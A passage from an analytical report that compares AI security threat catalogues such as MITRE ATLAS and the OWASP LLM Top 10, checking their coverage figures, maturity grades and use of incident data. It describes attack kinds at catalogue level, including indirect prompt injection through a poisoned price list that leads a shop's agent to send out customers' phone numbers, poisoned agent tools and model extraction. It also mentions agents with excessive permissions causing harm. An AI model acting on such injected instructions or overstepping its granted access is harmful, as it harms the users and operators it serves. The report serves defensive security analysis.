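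Two of the results also appear to contradict each other. According to the abstract, no framework achieves "majority coverage" of any single category, yet OWASP covers 65.3% of the whole list, which would be impossible if it covered no more than half of each category. "Majority coverage" may instead refer to the paper's target of an average score of 2. A framework that scored 2 on 126 of the 193 threats (65.3%) and 1 on the rest would average only 1.65. The abstract doesn't confirm this reading, so quoting both statements together could mislead.

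Finally, all 193 threats count equally. Nguyen and colleagues classified their candidates into those that attackers had already used, those that researchers had shown or argued were possible, and those that were only emerging risks. Scoring the first group separately would have been a useful step towards weighting coverage by incidents.

### Can defenders use what a catalogue covers?

A catalogue may describe an attack fully without explaining what to do about it. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group whose contributors include people from Google, Cisco and Amazon, considered this problem in *Preparing Defenders of AI Systems* (2025). The paper reviews frameworks in words and does not score them.

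| Framework | What CoSAI considers useful | What it considers missing |
|---|---|---|
| NIST's AI risk management documents | A strong basis for finding and managing risks systematically | Specific advice on mitigation |
| ATLAS | Effective descriptions of attackers' tactics | Defensive countermeasures |
| OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications | Advice that organisations can act on at once | AI systems other than language models, and links to company-wide risk management |
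| AWS Generative AI Security Scoping Matrix | Help in deciding who is responsible for what | Detailed instructions |
| MIT AI Risk Repository | More than 1,000 risks, useful for discovering ones a team has overlooked | Practical advice for defenders |

CoSAI's recommendations nearly reverse the order that coverage alone would give. The MIT repository has by far the longest list, but CoSAI recommends it only for discovering risks. OWASP's list has ten entries, and CoSAI attributes its success to putting practical advice ahead of completeness.

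CoSAI's main complaint is that few documents connect general guidance with detailed guidance. Company directors read about how much risk to accept, and engineers read about changes to arrays of numbers. A team told to "establish AI governance" still has to work out which controls to build. CoSAI also complains that security teams waste time reconciling the different terms that overlapping frameworks use, and would like the field to agree on a single taxonomy of threats.

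CoSAI's criticism of ATLAS is somewhat too harsh, since MITRE counted 26 mitigations in ATLAS two months after CoSAI approved its paper. But CoSAI compares ATLAS with D3FEND, MITRE's separate catalogue of defensive methods for ordinary networks, and 26 mitigations are few by that standard. CoSAI also judges NIST mainly by its risk management documents, so the verdict on NIST doesn't show how well NIST's attack taxonomy covers attacks.

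CoSAI gives no scores, so no one can check its arithmetic or recalculate its results for a later release. But one could turn its approach into a measurement by using defenders' tasks as the reference list and counting how many each catalogue supports. CoSAI argues, for instance, that a bank using a language model needs to check the model's outputs, classify its data and keep a record of decisions for auditors. OWASP might well score higher than ATLAS on a list of such tasks but lower on a list of attack steps.

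CoSAI's scope also shows how much the choice of reference list matters. It excludes hallucinations, misinformation and hateful content as outside security. If a reference list followed that scope, Cisco's 25 categories of harmful content and OWASP's entry on misinformation would not count as coverage.

### Thirty-six attack families, or 35?

Failure First, a project that tests attacks on AI models and robots, compared six frameworks and tools with its own list of 36 attack families. The last three rows of the table list automated testing tools rather than catalogues.

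| Framework or tool | Families covered | Published percentage | Percentage of 36 | Percentage of 35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATLAS | 22 | 63% | 61% | 63% |
| OWASP LLM Top 10 (2025) | 19 | 54% | 53% | 54% |
| OWASP Agentic Top 10 | 19 | 54% | 53% | 54% |
| PyRIT | 5 | 14% | 14% | 14% |
| Garak | 4 | 11% | 11% | 11% |
| DeepTeam | 3 | 9% | 8% | 9% |

All six published percentages fit a list of 35 families, and four of them don't fit a list of 36. Failure First also reports that ATLAS misses 13 families, or 37%, which again implies a list of 35. Most likely, someone added a family to the list and updated only some of the figures. Similarly, Failure First counts ten families that no framework covers but names only nine.

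An error of two percentage points makes it hard to know which list the authors scored, though it doesn't change the ranking. What the list contains has a much larger effect. Failure First counts 23 of the families as requiring a physical body or reasoning about physical actions, such as a jailbreak written for a drone that also works on a humanoid robot. Most companies that use a chatbot could ignore these families.

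They also affect what counts as a match. Only 13 of the 36 families don't involve physical action, so at least nine of the 22 that ATLAS is said to cover must involve it. Failure First writes that ATLAS covers most of the physical families partially at best, through its very general technique for crafting adversarial data, so some of the 22 are probably partial matches. If all nine were partial matches, and partial matches didn't count, ATLAS's coverage would fall to 13 of the 36 families, or 36%.

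Failure First calls all 36 attack families empirically tested, but reports measured success rates for only seven of the ten that ATLAS does not cover. One of those seven tries to make a robot move unsafely, and its success rate was 0% because the models refused. That family may still belong on a list of things to test, but it is weak evidence that ATLAS has a dangerous gap.

The general finding about robots is more convincing than the percentages. A series of movements can injure someone even though no single instruction looks harmful, and a filter that checks text for dangerous words will miss this kind of attack. Failure First recommends that ATLAS add tactics for such attacks, and MITRE could consider doing so whether the correct figure is 61% or 63%.

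### The wrong release and the wrong tactic

A comparison that uses an old release can report gaps that have since been filled. For example, a March 2026 research note from the Cloud Security Alliance reported that ATLAS lacked Command and Control, the tactic for communicating with compromised systems, but the note assessed an older version with 15 tactics.

The figure of 15 tactics was out of date. It matches the September 2025 release of ATLAS, but ATLAS had 16 tactics by that November, and Vectra AI reports that MITRE had released version 5.4.0 by February 2026.

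The note seems to have been wrong about the older release as well. In the data file for release 2026.07, MITRE gives April 2024 as the creation date of Command and Control. The tactic missing in September 2025 was almost certainly Lateral Movement, which MITRE added the following month.

A company that relied on the note might have invented its own category for Command and Control, then found that its records didn't match anyone else's. It might also have missed that the September release had no tactic for an intruder moving from one AI system to another. Checking would have taken a few minutes, since the public file gives each tactic's creation date.

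## What evidence does an attack need to enter each catalogue?

A coverage score counts every entry equally, regardless of the evidence for it. One catalogue may list an attack because criminals used it last month, while another may list the same attack because a researcher once made it work in a laboratory.

### From reported intrusions to expert votes

ATT&CK has the strictest rule. MITRE (2026) describes it as "grounded in real-world observations", and its contributors mostly work from public reports of intrusions. MITRE can be this strict because there are plenty of real attackers on ordinary networks to study. Version 19 covered 178 groups and 949 pieces of software, according to MITRE, and less than six months later version 20 had four more groups and 22 more pieces of software.

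ATLAS started in 2021 with 13 case studies, so accepting only attacks that criminals had already used would have left it very short. In 2023, MITRE wrote that it based ATLAS on "real-world attack observations and realistic demonstrations" from AI red teams and security groups. An attack can therefore enter ATLAS before any criminal has used it, provided someone has shown that it works on something like a real system.

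Vassilev and colleagues based NIST's taxonomy mainly on published research, so an attack needs to have been described in a paper but need not have harmed anyone. OWASP relies on experts, who propose risks and vote on them, although it also looked at incident data for its 2026 list. Cisco includes attacks it expects as well as documented ones.

| Catalogue | What usually gets an attack in | What a reader can infer from the entry alone |
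|---|---|---|
| ATT&CK | A public report of its use | Real attackers have used it |
| ATLAS | An incident, a demonstration or a research result | Someone has tried it or shown that it works |
| NIST | Published research | Researchers have studied it |
| OWASP | Experts' proposals and votes | Many practitioners worry about it |
| Cisco | Documentation or expectation | Cisco considers it a plausible threat |

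Membership inference has an entry in NIST's taxonomy, in Cisco's and in ATLAS. ATT&CK's rule would exclude it until someone reported a real attacker using it. To enter OWASP's list, it would need enough votes to replace one of the ten risks already there.

### Feasible, demonstrated, realized

ATLAS mixes several kinds of evidence, and for its first four years a reader had to go through the case studies to find out which kind a technique had. In September 2025, MITRE added a field called technique maturity, with three grades:

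- Feasible means that someone has shown the technique to work in a research or academic setting.
- Demonstrated means that a red team exercise or other demonstration has shown it to be effective on a realistic AI-enabled system.
- Realized means that an attacker has used it in a real incident that targeted an AI-enabled system.

In release 2026.07, MITRE grades 178 entries. Counting them by hand gives these totals:

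| Grade | Techniques | Sub-techniques | All entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feasible | 5 | 13 | 18 (10%) |
| Demonstrated | 51 | 41 | 92 (52%) |
| Realized | 45 | 23 | 68 (38%) |
| Total | 101 | 77 | 178 |

Fewer than two in five entries are supported by a real attack. The share is 45% for techniques alone and 30% for sub-techniques alone, so a quoted percentage can mislead if readers don't know which entries were counted.

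The Feasible entries don't fit MITRE's 2023 description of ATLAS, because a laboratory result is neither a real attack nor a realistic demonstration. Nine of the 18 have creation dates in May 2021, so ATLAS has apparently accepted some attacks based on research evidence since the beginning.

MITRE also labels each case study as an incident or an exercise, which should correspond roughly to the top two grades. Its published totals, such as the 33 case studies of September 2025, combine the two. The grades don't show how many case studies are incidents, because one incident can count as evidence for every technique the attacker used. If each incident involved eight different techniques, nine incidents would be enough to account for all 68 Realized entries, but there could equally be dozens. Finding the split requires counting the labels on the case studies one by one.

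### Three grades traced to their sources

The grades in MITRE's file are harder to check than they should be, because no entry says which paper or case study its grade is based on, and only 16 of the 178 entries list any references. A reader can look for case studies that use a Demonstrated or Realized technique. A Feasible technique is unlikely to have one, because a case study would normally have led to a higher grade. Its references are then the only evidence to check, and 15 of the 18 Feasible entries have none.

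Resource-Intensive Queries (AML.T0034.001), graded Feasible, does have references. The attacker runs up the victim's bill by sending a model inputs that take an unusual amount of computing to process. MITRE cites the research paper *Sponge Examples* (2020), on inputs that make vision and language models use as much energy and time as possible, which is enough for a grade of Feasible. The other reference, OWASP's Top 10 for 2025, adds little evidence because its ranking comes mainly from votes. Someone who found this risk in both catalogues might mistakenly think that two organisations had confirmed it independently.

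Indirect prompt injection (AML.T0051.001), for example, is graded Demonstrated. Its entry has no references, but the evidence is in the case study of Zenity's email attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot (AML.CS0026). The grade is right on that evidence, because the attackers were researchers and their target was a commercial product, which takes the attack well beyond a laboratory test.

The Realized example is Implementation (AML.T0110.001), a sub-technique of AI Agent Tool Poisoning in which an attacker changes a tool's code so that the tool does its normal job and something harmful as well. MITRE gives the example of an email tool that sends the user's message and secretly copies it to the attacker. It cites *First Malicious MCP in the Wild*, an article by the security company Koi about a backdoored email tool that stole its users' emails. In a related entry, MITRE cites the same article to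 support the statement that attackers have taken private user data this way.

This grade seems earned too, although it rests on a single company's report and the entry doesn't mention how many users lost emails.

MITRE's grade for Deepfake-Assisted Phishing (AML.T0052.001) does not match the evidence in its entry. The technique uses a faked voice or face to trick someone into handing over money or passwords. MITRE grades it Feasible, the grade for laboratory results. But the entry cites ten records from the AI Incident Database, including a fake video call that reportedly cost the engineering firm Arup $25 million, and describes "extensive" campaigns by real attackers.

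MITRE probably gave the deepfake entry this grade because it added the entry only in April 2026 and hasn't connected it to a case study. The grade could also reflect that these fraudsters targeted people, whereas Realized requires an attack on an AI-enabled system, but this is less likely because MITRE doesn't apply that condition consistently. It grades Generate Malicious Commands as Realized and cites malware that APT28 used, which didn't attack an AI system but got its commands from a language model hosted on Hugging Face.

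### A technique can outrank its own variants

No sub-technique in release 2026.07 has a higher grade than its parent. This makes sense, because anyone who poisons a tool's code has also poisoned a tool. But a sub-technique can have a lower grade than its parent, as 28 of the 51 sub-techniques with a Realized parent do.

Prompt injection is the example most likely to mislead. MITRE grades the general technique and direct injection as Realized, but indirect injection only as Demonstrated. Someone could accurately report that MITRE has recorded real attackers using prompt injection, and a shop worried about instructions hidden in a supplier's price list would wrongly conclude that this included indirect injection.

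AI Agent Tool Poisoning has one sub-technique at each grade: poisoning a tool's code (Realized), the description of the tool given to the model (Demonstrated), or the answer the tool sends back (Feasible). For the Feasible sub-technique, MITRE cites the technical specification of the Model Context Protocol and two OWASP security guides. These explain why the attack should work, but none is a research study, so the cited evidence looks weak even for the lowest grade.

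Three Realized techniques have no Realized sub-technique. One is Phishing, probably because an ordinary phishing email counts towards the parent technique, while both sub-techniques require the attacker to use AI.

These differences matter because ATLAS now lets users filter the matrix by maturity. Cunningham and Dotter present the filter as a way to prioritise emerging and mature threats. If the shop's team displays only Realized entries while preparing for the attack with the price list, they will see Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation, the step that sends the phone numbers out. The filter will hide RAG Poisoning and indirect prompt injection, which are both Demonstrated, even though these are the two earlier steps at which the team could stop the attack.

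### Do ordinary intrusion steps reach the top grade more easily?

Entries in MITRE's file that refer to a technique in ATT&CK are somewhat more likely to be graded Realized. Of these 37 entries, 18 (49%) have that grade, compared with 50 of the other 141 (35%). Sub-techniques generally have lower grades and few of them refer to ATT&CK, so comparing techniques alone is fairer. The result is similar, with 16 of 28 (57%) against 29 of 73 (40%).

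The difference may come partly from how these techniques entered ATLAS. MITRE (2021) imported several of them from ATT&CK because they appeared in case studies, so those were already linked to an attack when they were added.

The gap isn't much bigger, despite how common ordinary hacking is, because Realized is supposed to count only incidents involving AI-enabled systems. OS Credential Dumping is therefore only Demonstrated in ATLAS, even though ATT&CK records APT28 stealing Windows passwords this way. The Demonstrated label is not evidence that password theft happens mostly in red-team exercises.

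Attacks on the model itself vary a lot:

| Attack | ATLAS entry | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Evade AI Model | Realized |
| Data poisoning | Training Data Poisoning | Realized |
| Model extraction | Extract AI Model | Realized |
| Direct prompt injection | LLM Prompt Injection: Direct | Realized |
| Indirect prompt injection | LLM Prompt Injection: Indirect | Demonstrated |
| Using a backdoor | Insert Backdoor Trigger | Demonstrated |
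| Membership inference | Infer Training Data Membership | Feasible |
| Model inversion | Invert AI Model | Feasible |

The two attacks that reveal something about the training data, membership inference and inversion, are still at the bottom after five years in the catalogue. Attackers may be using them anyway, since both can look like normal queries and a victim may never notice.

The entries on adversarial data, meaning inputs altered to fool a model, show a similar difference between research and practice. ATLAS has three sub-techniques in which an algorithm computes the alteration, and MITRE grades all three as Demonstrated. It grades Manual Modification, in which the attacker changes the input by hand, as Realized. Much of the research on evasion concerns the algorithms, but the attackers in MITRE's records seem not to have used them.

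### What "Realized" leaves out

One incident is enough for the top grade, Realized, so an attack that a single criminal tried in 2021 gets the same grade as one that thousands of criminals use every day. The definition also doesn't provide for lowering a grade. The 2016 attack on the chatbot Tay would be enough by itself to qualify Training Data Poisoning as Realized.

MITRE's definition of Realized doesn't require the attack to succeed. A Feasible technique must work and a Demonstrated one must be effective, but a Realized one only needs to have been "used" by an attacker. On a literal reading, a failed attempt would move a technique from Demonstrated to Realized, though MITRE may not intend this.

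The grade also does not measure harm, so the $77 million attack on a tax authority would get the same grade as an incident in which the victim lost an afternoon.

A company deciding what to fix first needs all of this information. A rough estimate of the risk from one technique is

expected yearly loss = attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × cost of a success

In an invented example, the shop expects one attempt every five years at a Realized technique, with a 10% chance of success and a cost of $10,000 if it succeeds. The expected loss is 0.2 × 0.1 × $10,000, or $200 a year. The shop also expects one attempt every two years at a Demonstrated technique, with an 80% chance of success and a cost of $5,000. The expected loss is 0.5 × 0.8 × $5,000, or $2,000 a year. The Demonstrated technique deserves more attention because its expected loss is ten times higher, even though its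 maturity grade is lower. The maturity field doesn't include the frequency of attempts, the chance of success or the cost, which are all needed for this comparison.

The grade still has a narrower use, since a Realized technique and the incident behind it may convince a manager who doubts that anyone would really attack a chatbot.

### Should a catalogue list attacks that nobody has used?

The case for listing attacks before they cause an incident is that some defences take months to build, and a catalogue that lists attacks only afterwards can't help the first victim. If the shop's developers learn about indirect prompt injection before they connect the assistant to the refund system, they can require an employee to approve each refund. Adding that safeguard would be much harder once staff relied on automatic refunds.

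Attackers can also read research. MITRE's file has an entry, graded Realized, for obtaining existing code for attacks on AI, including code that researchers publish so that others can repeat their experiments. If a catalogue left out an attack because it had appeared only in a paper, busy defenders would not see it there, but attackers could still download the code.

Model extraction also went from research to crime, after researchers first copied models through online services. In an entry from March 2026, MITRE cites the AI company Anthropic on "distillation attacks", in which someone trains their own model on the answers of another company's model. MITRE also describes how commercial resellers of AI access can support such copying on a large scale. A company that had limited queries because of the early papers would have been better prepared, although determined attackers can spread their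 queries over many accounts.

The argument against is that teams have limited time. If a team needs half a day to test its system against each entry, all 178 will take 89 working days, while the 68 Realized ones will take 34. The team might do more good by spending the other 55 days on protecting against stolen passwords. Nine of the Feasible entries have had no case in five years that would raise their grade, so a team that tested against them in 2021 may have gained very little.

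Unobserved attacks can also fill a catalogue, because imagining a new variant is easier than finding a real incident. Of the 15 techniques and sub-techniques that MITRE added in September 2025, 14 were graded Demonstrated ten months later and only one, Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation, was graded Realized. This could mean that the warning came in good time or that researchers are well ahead of criminals. Ten months is too short to tell, and some victims may not have reported attacks.

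On balance, including unobserved attacks and grading them is better than leaving them out, because a reader can ignore a low grade but can't look up a missing entry. It also addresses part of Cisco's complaint that ATLAS relies on documented attacks, since 110 of its 178 entries are graded as having no real incident behind them. But grading works only if the grades are right and readers can check them. MITRE could make checking easier with little effort by naming, next to each grade, the paper or case study that supports it.

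ATT&CK's strict rule remains reasonable for ordinary networks, where defenders already have hundreds of observed techniques to deal with.

How seriously to take a low grade depends on what the attacker could gain. A hospital that trained a model on rare-disease patients' records should test it for membership inference, even though the technique is graded only Feasible, because a leaked diagnosis can't be made secret again. The shop, which trains no models, can leave that test to its supplier.

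## What happened when OWASP compared its 2026 ranking with incident data?

Until 2026, OWASP ranked the risks in its Top 10 for language-model applications by expert judgement alone. For the 2026 edition, it also used incident data, which it gave a quarter of the weight. Ranking by incident data alone would have left prompt injection out of the top ten and put misinformation near the top. OWASP kept prompt injection first and moved misinformation from ninth place to seventh.

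### How OWASP made the list

OWASP (2024) describes its Top 10 as a community-driven effort that started in 2023. According to Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026), every edition before 2026, including the 2025 edition released in November 2024, was based on the votes of hundreds of practitioners. Steve Wilson, the project's founder and co-chair, told the software security company ReversingLabs that the risks were purely theoretical when the first list appeared, and that 2026 was the first time the project had enough data to influence the decision.

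The 2026 procedure had four main steps:

1. Practitioners voted on which risks matter most.
2. The project collected 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms involving AI.
3. It built classifiers, which are programs that read a record and assign it to a category. They found enough detail to sort 6,639 of the records.
4. It combined the results, with three-quarters of the weight on the vote and a quarter on the records.

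The project leaders said they gave incident records a quarter of the weight because the list is a consensus product that "one noisy year of data" shouldn't overturn. ReversingLabs reports that this was enough to move a risk by a tier when the vote and the records differed widely. The often-quoted figure of 7,714 incidents overstates how many affected the ranking, because 1,075 of the records (14%) had too little detail.

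### What is in the 6,639 records?

Many of the records may not describe an attack or harm that happened outside a test. Vulnerability databases list flaws in software, and a company can report and fix a flaw before any attacker uses it. The harm database does record events, but such databases include many events that involve no attacker.

Articles by Help Net Security, ReversingLabs and Invicti quote OWASP's document but don't name the harm database or give its share of the records. If OWASP used the whole AI Incident Database as of March 2026, it would account for about 18% of the 7,714 records with each incident counted once, or 71% with every report counted. The counting method could make misinformation look rare or common, because a chatbot's false answer isn't a flaw in a particular version of a program and so would usually appear only in a harm database.

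The three articles don't explain how OWASP removed duplicates either. The rules for doing so can change the number of incidents counted. For example, a separate public dataset, *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents*, merges two entries if they share a vulnerability number, a source's identifier or a web address, or if they have similar titles and dates within a year of each other. One event could be counted twice if two newspaper reports of it had different titles and addresses. A security company's report on five separate attacks could become one entry, because all five would cite the same page.

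This dataset also defines incidents very broadly. It includes attacks that researchers have only demonstrated, and has an entry for each test in garak, a scanning tool for language models. One release of *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents* had 7,725 entries, almost the same number as OWASP collected. The similarity may be a coincidence, since neither the dataset's description nor the three articles say that OWASP used it.

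The articles also do not report how accurate OWASP's classifiers are. MIT uses a language model to classify reports from the AI Incident Database, and it states that the model agrees with a consensus of human experts about as well as two experts agree with each other. A similar figure from OWASP would help readers judge how far to trust its counts.

### One record, several risks

Accuracy also depends on which label counts as correct. *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽* (Eric, 2026), an article on the Taiwanese technology site iThome, describes a diagram in OWASP's document that divides the ten risks into three rings. The outer ring contains ways into a system, the centre contains the final impacts, and the middle ring contains four risks that usually make an attack worse: Excessive Agency, Hidden Context Exposure, Vector and Embedding Weaknesses, and Improper Output Handling.

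One incident can involve a risk from each ring, as the attack on the shop's assistant did. A classifier could reasonably file that attack under Prompt Injection, Excessive Agency or Sensitive Information Disclosure.

Suppose 1,000 records describe attacks that began with prompt injection. In 600 the attacker stole data, in 300 an agent took a harmful action, and in 100 the model only produced a strange answer. Classifying by cause would count all 1,000 as prompt injection, while classifying by result might count only the last 100. The three articles don't specify which rule OWASP used, or whether a record could count towards several risks.

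### Where each risk ended up

The table shows ranks in the vote and in the incident records where Help Net Security, ReversingLabs or Invicti reports them. A dash means none of the three gives a rank.

| Risk | 2025 list | Vote | Records | 2026 list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Injection | 1 | 1 | Outside the top ten | 1 |
| Sensitive Information Disclosure | 2 | Same as in the records | Same as in the vote | 2 |
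| Excessive Agency | 6 | High | High | 3 |
| Supply Chain | 3 | – | – | 4 |
| Data and Model Poisoning | 4 | – | – | 5 |
| Unbounded Consumption | 10 | Higher than before | – | 6 |
| Misinformation | 9 | Near the bottom | Near the top | 7 |
| Hidden Context Exposure (System Prompt Leakage in 2025) | 7 | – | – | 8 |
| Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | 8 | – | – | 9 |
| Improper Output Handling | 5 | – | – | 10 |

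Eight of the ten risks have a new number, but six of the ten are still in the same order relative to each other as in 2025. Of the other four, Excessive Agency, Unbounded Consumption and Misinformation rose, and Improper Output Handling fell. Supply Chain went from third to fourth only because Excessive Agency moved above it, so its new number is no reason for a company to spend less on checking its suppliers.

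Invicti calls Excessive Agency's rise the biggest on the list, but it rose three places and Unbounded Consumption rose four.

Anyone quoting these rankings should check which edition they come from. Eric found that on 12 August 2026 the official landing page for the Top 10 still listed the 2025 edition as the latest, although the 2026 list had been on another page of the same site for more than a week.

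### What a weight of 25% does

The weights alone don't determine the order. One simple method would be to average each risk's places:

combined place = 0.75 × place in the vote + 0.25 × place in the records

OWASP probably didn't combine the two rankings by averaging places, with weights of 0.75 for the vote and 0.25 for the records. Prompt injection came first in the vote and at best eleventh in the records, so its average would be at best 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5. If Sensitive Information Disclosure was second in both, it would average 2.0 and rank above prompt injection, but OWASP put it second overall.

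OWASP may have averaged scores instead. Suppose prompt injection scored 100 in the vote and 10 in the records, while Sensitive Information Disclosure scored 75 in both. The weighted averages are then 77.5 and 75, and prompt injection stays first. If the voters had given prompt injection 90 instead of 100, its average would have been 70 and it would have come second. Readers would need the actual scores to know how close the result was, and whether a slightly larger weight on the records would have changed which risk came first.

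### Is prompt injection rare because defences work?

The project leaders explain the low number of prompt injection records by a "defense effect". They say companies know about the attack and spend a lot to block it, so few successful cases reach the public databases. If they are right, a company that relaxed its defences would soon see more attacks succeed.

That explanation is plausible. A bank with good locks has few break-ins, but it still needs the locks. The records can't confirm the explanation, though, because they don't show how many attacks the defences stopped. There would also be few records if few criminals had tried prompt injection, if victims hadn't noticed it, or if the classifiers had filed it under its results.

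Other statements about the 2026 list don't fit the explanation well. Wilson told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their injection techniques faster than models are learning to detect them. If so, successful attacks should be getting more common, unless protection outside the model compensates. Invicti describes instructions hidden in images, audio or video as a mostly undefended route, so if there are few records of such attacks, defences can't be the reason.

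The explanation should apply to the other risks too, because companies also spend money on protecting their supply chains and confidential data, and successful defences would reduce recorded incidents of those kinds. Correcting only prompt injection for this effect would favour the risk that voters already put first.

OWASP could test the idea by asking companies how many injection attempts they block, and by comparing companies with strong and weak defences. If defences are stopping many attacks, companies with weak defences should report many more successful attacks for a similar number of attempts.

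Keeping prompt injection high on the list is still reasonable, because an attacker can use it to cause many of the other harms and no one has found a complete fix. In ReversingLabs' article, Jason Soroko of the security company Sectigo points out that SQL injection can be prevented by sending commands and data separately, but language models have no equivalent method. Each defence therefore only makes an attack less likely. This argument is based on how the models work, and the incident records don't add support for it.

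Expert opinion about prompt injection has also been wrong before. Wilson recalls that when the first list came out, the community thought developers could largely avoid it if they were careful enough. He now compares it to death and taxes because he considers it unavoidable.

### Why misinformation rose only two places

Misinformation came out low in the vote but high in the incident records. Invicti calls this the widest gap on the list, although prompt injection's fall from first place to outside the top ten looks at least as wide. Invicti may be measuring the gap in scores rather than places.

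OWASP partly followed the incident records here, because software now acts on a model's answers. In Invicti's example, a coding assistant reports a serious security flaw that doesn't exist, and an engineer spends three hours looking for it. If the shop's assistant misread the refund policy, it could pay out hundreds of wrong refunds before anyone noticed. Voters may have been thinking of older systems, in which a person read each answer and could ignore it.

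Another possible reason for the gap is that the voters were ranking security risks, and many of them may not regard a model error that no attacker caused as a security matter. If so, the gap doesn't mean that they underestimated how often such errors happen. Advait Patel, a cloud security engineer quoted by ReversingLabs, makes the related point that the vote reflects what practitioners worry about, while the records show what has caused harm.

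How much the move should matter to a company depends on how it uses the list. A team that stages attacks on a product can leave ordinary mistakes to quality testers, but a team responsible for everything the product might do wrong should give misinformation a higher priority than seventh.

### Excessive Agency and the other moves

Excessive Agency is the clearest case of agreement, because both the vote and the records supported a higher place. Wider use of agents creates more chances for one to do damage, and Jeremy London of Keeper Security told ReversingLabs that agents with memory, tools and permissions had become the norm by 2026. When OWASP first made the list, he said, most applications were simple chat interfaces.

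In the OWASP GenAI Security Project's announcement, Michael Bargury of Zenity also points to this agreement and advises companies to start by limiting what a manipulated agent can access. Zenity sells security for AI agents and sponsors the project, so it benefits from this result, though that doesn't make the advice bad.

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Voters read news about the same incidents that end up in the databases, so the two sources aren't independent. Also, people can blame nearly any accident with an agent on excessive permissions, so that category will collect a lot of records as agents spread.

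Unbounded Consumption rose in the ranking mainly because of the voters, according to Help Net Security. In ReversingLabs' article, Eilon Cohen of Pillar Security explains that one request to an agent can set off dozens or hundreds of operations, and that an agent stuck in a loop can run up a bill even without an attacker. The articles don't report whether the records supported this rise.

Improper Output Handling fell furthest, from fifth to last. Patel says it fell because everything above it became more urgent, not because the risk became smaller. The ranking can't show whether he's right because it doesn't measure how large each risk is. The records might help if OWASP published yearly counts for each risk, since a steady count would support him. But OWASP widened the entry in 2026, so the new count would need adjusting before being compared with the old one.

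### Could the records have revealed a missing risk?

Comparing the ranking with incident data can show that a listed risk deserves a higher or lower place. It's much less suited to finding risks missing from the list, because classifiers assign records to existing categories. They will probably put a record of an unlisted risk in the closest category, so nobody will notice that a new one is needed.

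OWASP left out 1,075 records because they had too little detail to sort, so they don't show whether some incidents fit none of the categories. Help Net Security, ReversingLabs and Invicti don't say how many records were clear but fit no category.

However, OWASP may have used more than ten categories. Invicti reports that the records alone would have put prompt injection outside the top ten, which would be impossible with only ten categories. If this is literally true, at least ten other categories had more records. Since prompt injection is on the final list, only nine of them can be there too, so at least one risk with more recorded cases was left off. Alternatively, OWASP may have meant only that prompt injection had too few records to qualify for the list.

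The list added some new risks, but as parts of existing entries. Data and Model Poisoning, for example, now includes attackers who misuse fine-tuning. This keeps the list at ten entries but makes a gap harder to notice, since a broad enough entry will fit almost any record. A better test would be to ask people who hadn't seen the list to sort a random sample of a few hundred records into groups of similar cases. If a large group of records matched none of the ten risks, OWASP would have good reason to add an entry for it.

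### Criticism of the new ranking

In ReversingLabs' article, Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, objects to ranking Excessive Agency so high. He argues that an AI system needs freedom to find and repair its own security flaws, so restricting it could make it less secure. He agrees in principle with OWASP's advice to limit the damage a fooled model can do, but he expects companies to respond by adding approval steps. He thinks these can't work well because an agent behaves a little differently each time it runs. He prefers systems that detect failures quickly and adapt. ReversingLabs reports no reply from OWASP.

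Maccherone doesn't dispute that agents with too much freedom have caused harm, so this objection is more to the remedy than to the ranking. It is also too general, because an assistant that repairs its own code may need permission to change that code but not to send customers' phone numbers to strangers. In the same article, Dave Hayes of FusionAuth recommends giving a model access only to the data it needs, for a short time. A company can enforce such a limit without predicting what the model will do.

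According to ReversingLabs, the project leaders also claim that they can now back their advice on limiting damage with evidence. The incident records give some support, because they suggest that agents with too many permissions cause real harm. But they don't show that companies that followed the advice suffered less. To show that, OWASP would have to compare the losses of similar companies with and without such limits.

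## Do independently recorded incidents fit ATLAS?

OWASP used incident records to adjust the order of its list. Researchers can also use them to test ATLAS by taking attacks that someone other than MITRE collected and trying to match each step to an ATLAS technique.

There are two questions to ask in such a test. An analyst who has to record attacks wants to know whether every observed attack has a technique. A team deciding what to defend against may care more about whether every technique has an observed attack. The share of attacks that fit a catalogue's techniques is a form of incident-weighted coverage. The share of techniques with an observed attack needs a measure of its own:

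techniques observed = techniques seen in at least one attack / all techniques

Analysts try to label 100 attacks using a hypothetical catalogue of 50 techniques. They can label 90 of the attacks, using only 10 of the techniques. The catalogue therefore describes 90% of the attacks, but only 20% of its techniques have been observed in an attack. If the publisher deleted the 40 unused techniques, the share of techniques observed would rise to 100% and the share of attacks described would stay at 90%, but the catalogue could no longer be used to warn people about attacks that nobody has tried yet.

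### From 254 records to 12 cases

In *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems*, Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues (2025) searched the AI Incident Database, research papers and reports of software flaws for threats missing from ATLAS.

They used a program to search the database's records from 2003 to 2024 for keywords such as "attack", and got 254 results. They kept the 18 that involved tactics or techniques from ATLAS or ATT&CK. Removing duplicates left 12 cases, none of which was an ATLAS case study at the time.

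The 12 cases can't reveal a missing technique, because any attack that matched nothing in ATLAS or ATT&CK was excluded. If the other 236 results describe real attacks on AI systems, 93% of what the search found fits neither catalogue. If most of them are stories in which "attack" means a dog bite or a hostile speech, they have no bearing on ATLAS. Foundjem and colleagues call all 254 results attacks and say they read the descriptions to verify them, but they don't break down the reasons for dropping so many.

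The study identifies its copy of ATLAS by its contents: 14 tactics, 52 techniques, 39 sub-techniques and 26 case studies. That copy must be older than the September 2025 release, which was larger. ATLAS had grown again by the time the study appeared in December 2025, so it may already have included some of the study's "new" threats.

The study appears to build on *Threat Assessment in Machine Learning based Systems* (2022), which also combined ATLAS, the AI Incident Database and security flaws reported in machine learning software. According to that paper, the database gives no clear information about attackers' techniques or the models involved. This limited the earlier study and affects the newer one too.

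### Are the 12 cases attacks on AI?

Most of the incidents probably aren't attacks on a deployed AI system. The table groups them based on their titles and what is widely known about them. Foundjem and colleagues don't group them this way.

| Kind of event | Cases |
|---|---|
| Someone reportedly used AI against people or organisations | Tek Fog, an Indian propaganda app; a pro-Russian disinformation network; a drone attack on fighters in Libya; a $35 million bank fraud with a cloned voice |
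| Research or commentary on possible attacks | Two reports on fooling Tesla's Autopilot; an article on prompt injection against GPT-3; a study of hand-written inputs that fool language models |
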